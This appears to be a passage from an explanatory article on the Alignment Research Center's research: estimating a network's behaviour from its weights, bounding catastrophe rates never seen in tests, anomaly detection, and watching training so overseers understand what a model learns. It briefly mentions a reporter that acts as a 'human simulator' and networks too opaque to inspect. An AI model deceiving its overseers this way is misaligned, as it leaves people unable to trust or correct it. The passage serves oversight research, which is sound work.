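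That progress has mostly concerned a more basic task, predicting a network's behaviour from its weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal view, illustrates the approach with the problem of estimating an average score. Each whole number below 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 numbers are checked at random and their scores add up to 40, the ordinary estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's kind of estimate starts from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally likely and unrelated from one number to the next. Each check then corrects only the guess for that number, so the estimate is 40/2^30, which is almost zero.

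The same caution makes sense for a reporter, since anyone who assumes that unchecked scenes resemble checked ones will trust a human simulator. ARC wants estimates that don't rely on this assumption, and hopes to use them to calculate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if it has never done so in a test. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that estimates their average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights structure, which the estimate has to account for.

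Anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan and is "mostly on the back burner". A researcher at the Alignment Research Center says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that they could not begin to say how it would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director says the aim is still to explain how networks behave and use those explanations to detect misalignment, and calls this an ambitious bet.

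The 2026 plan also returns to a point from the 2019 discussion of universality, that an overseer has to understand both the model and how training produced it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a trained network could be that opaque, inspecting the finished weights would not reveal what it has learned. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, so that whatever the model learns also becomes available to the system that judges it.
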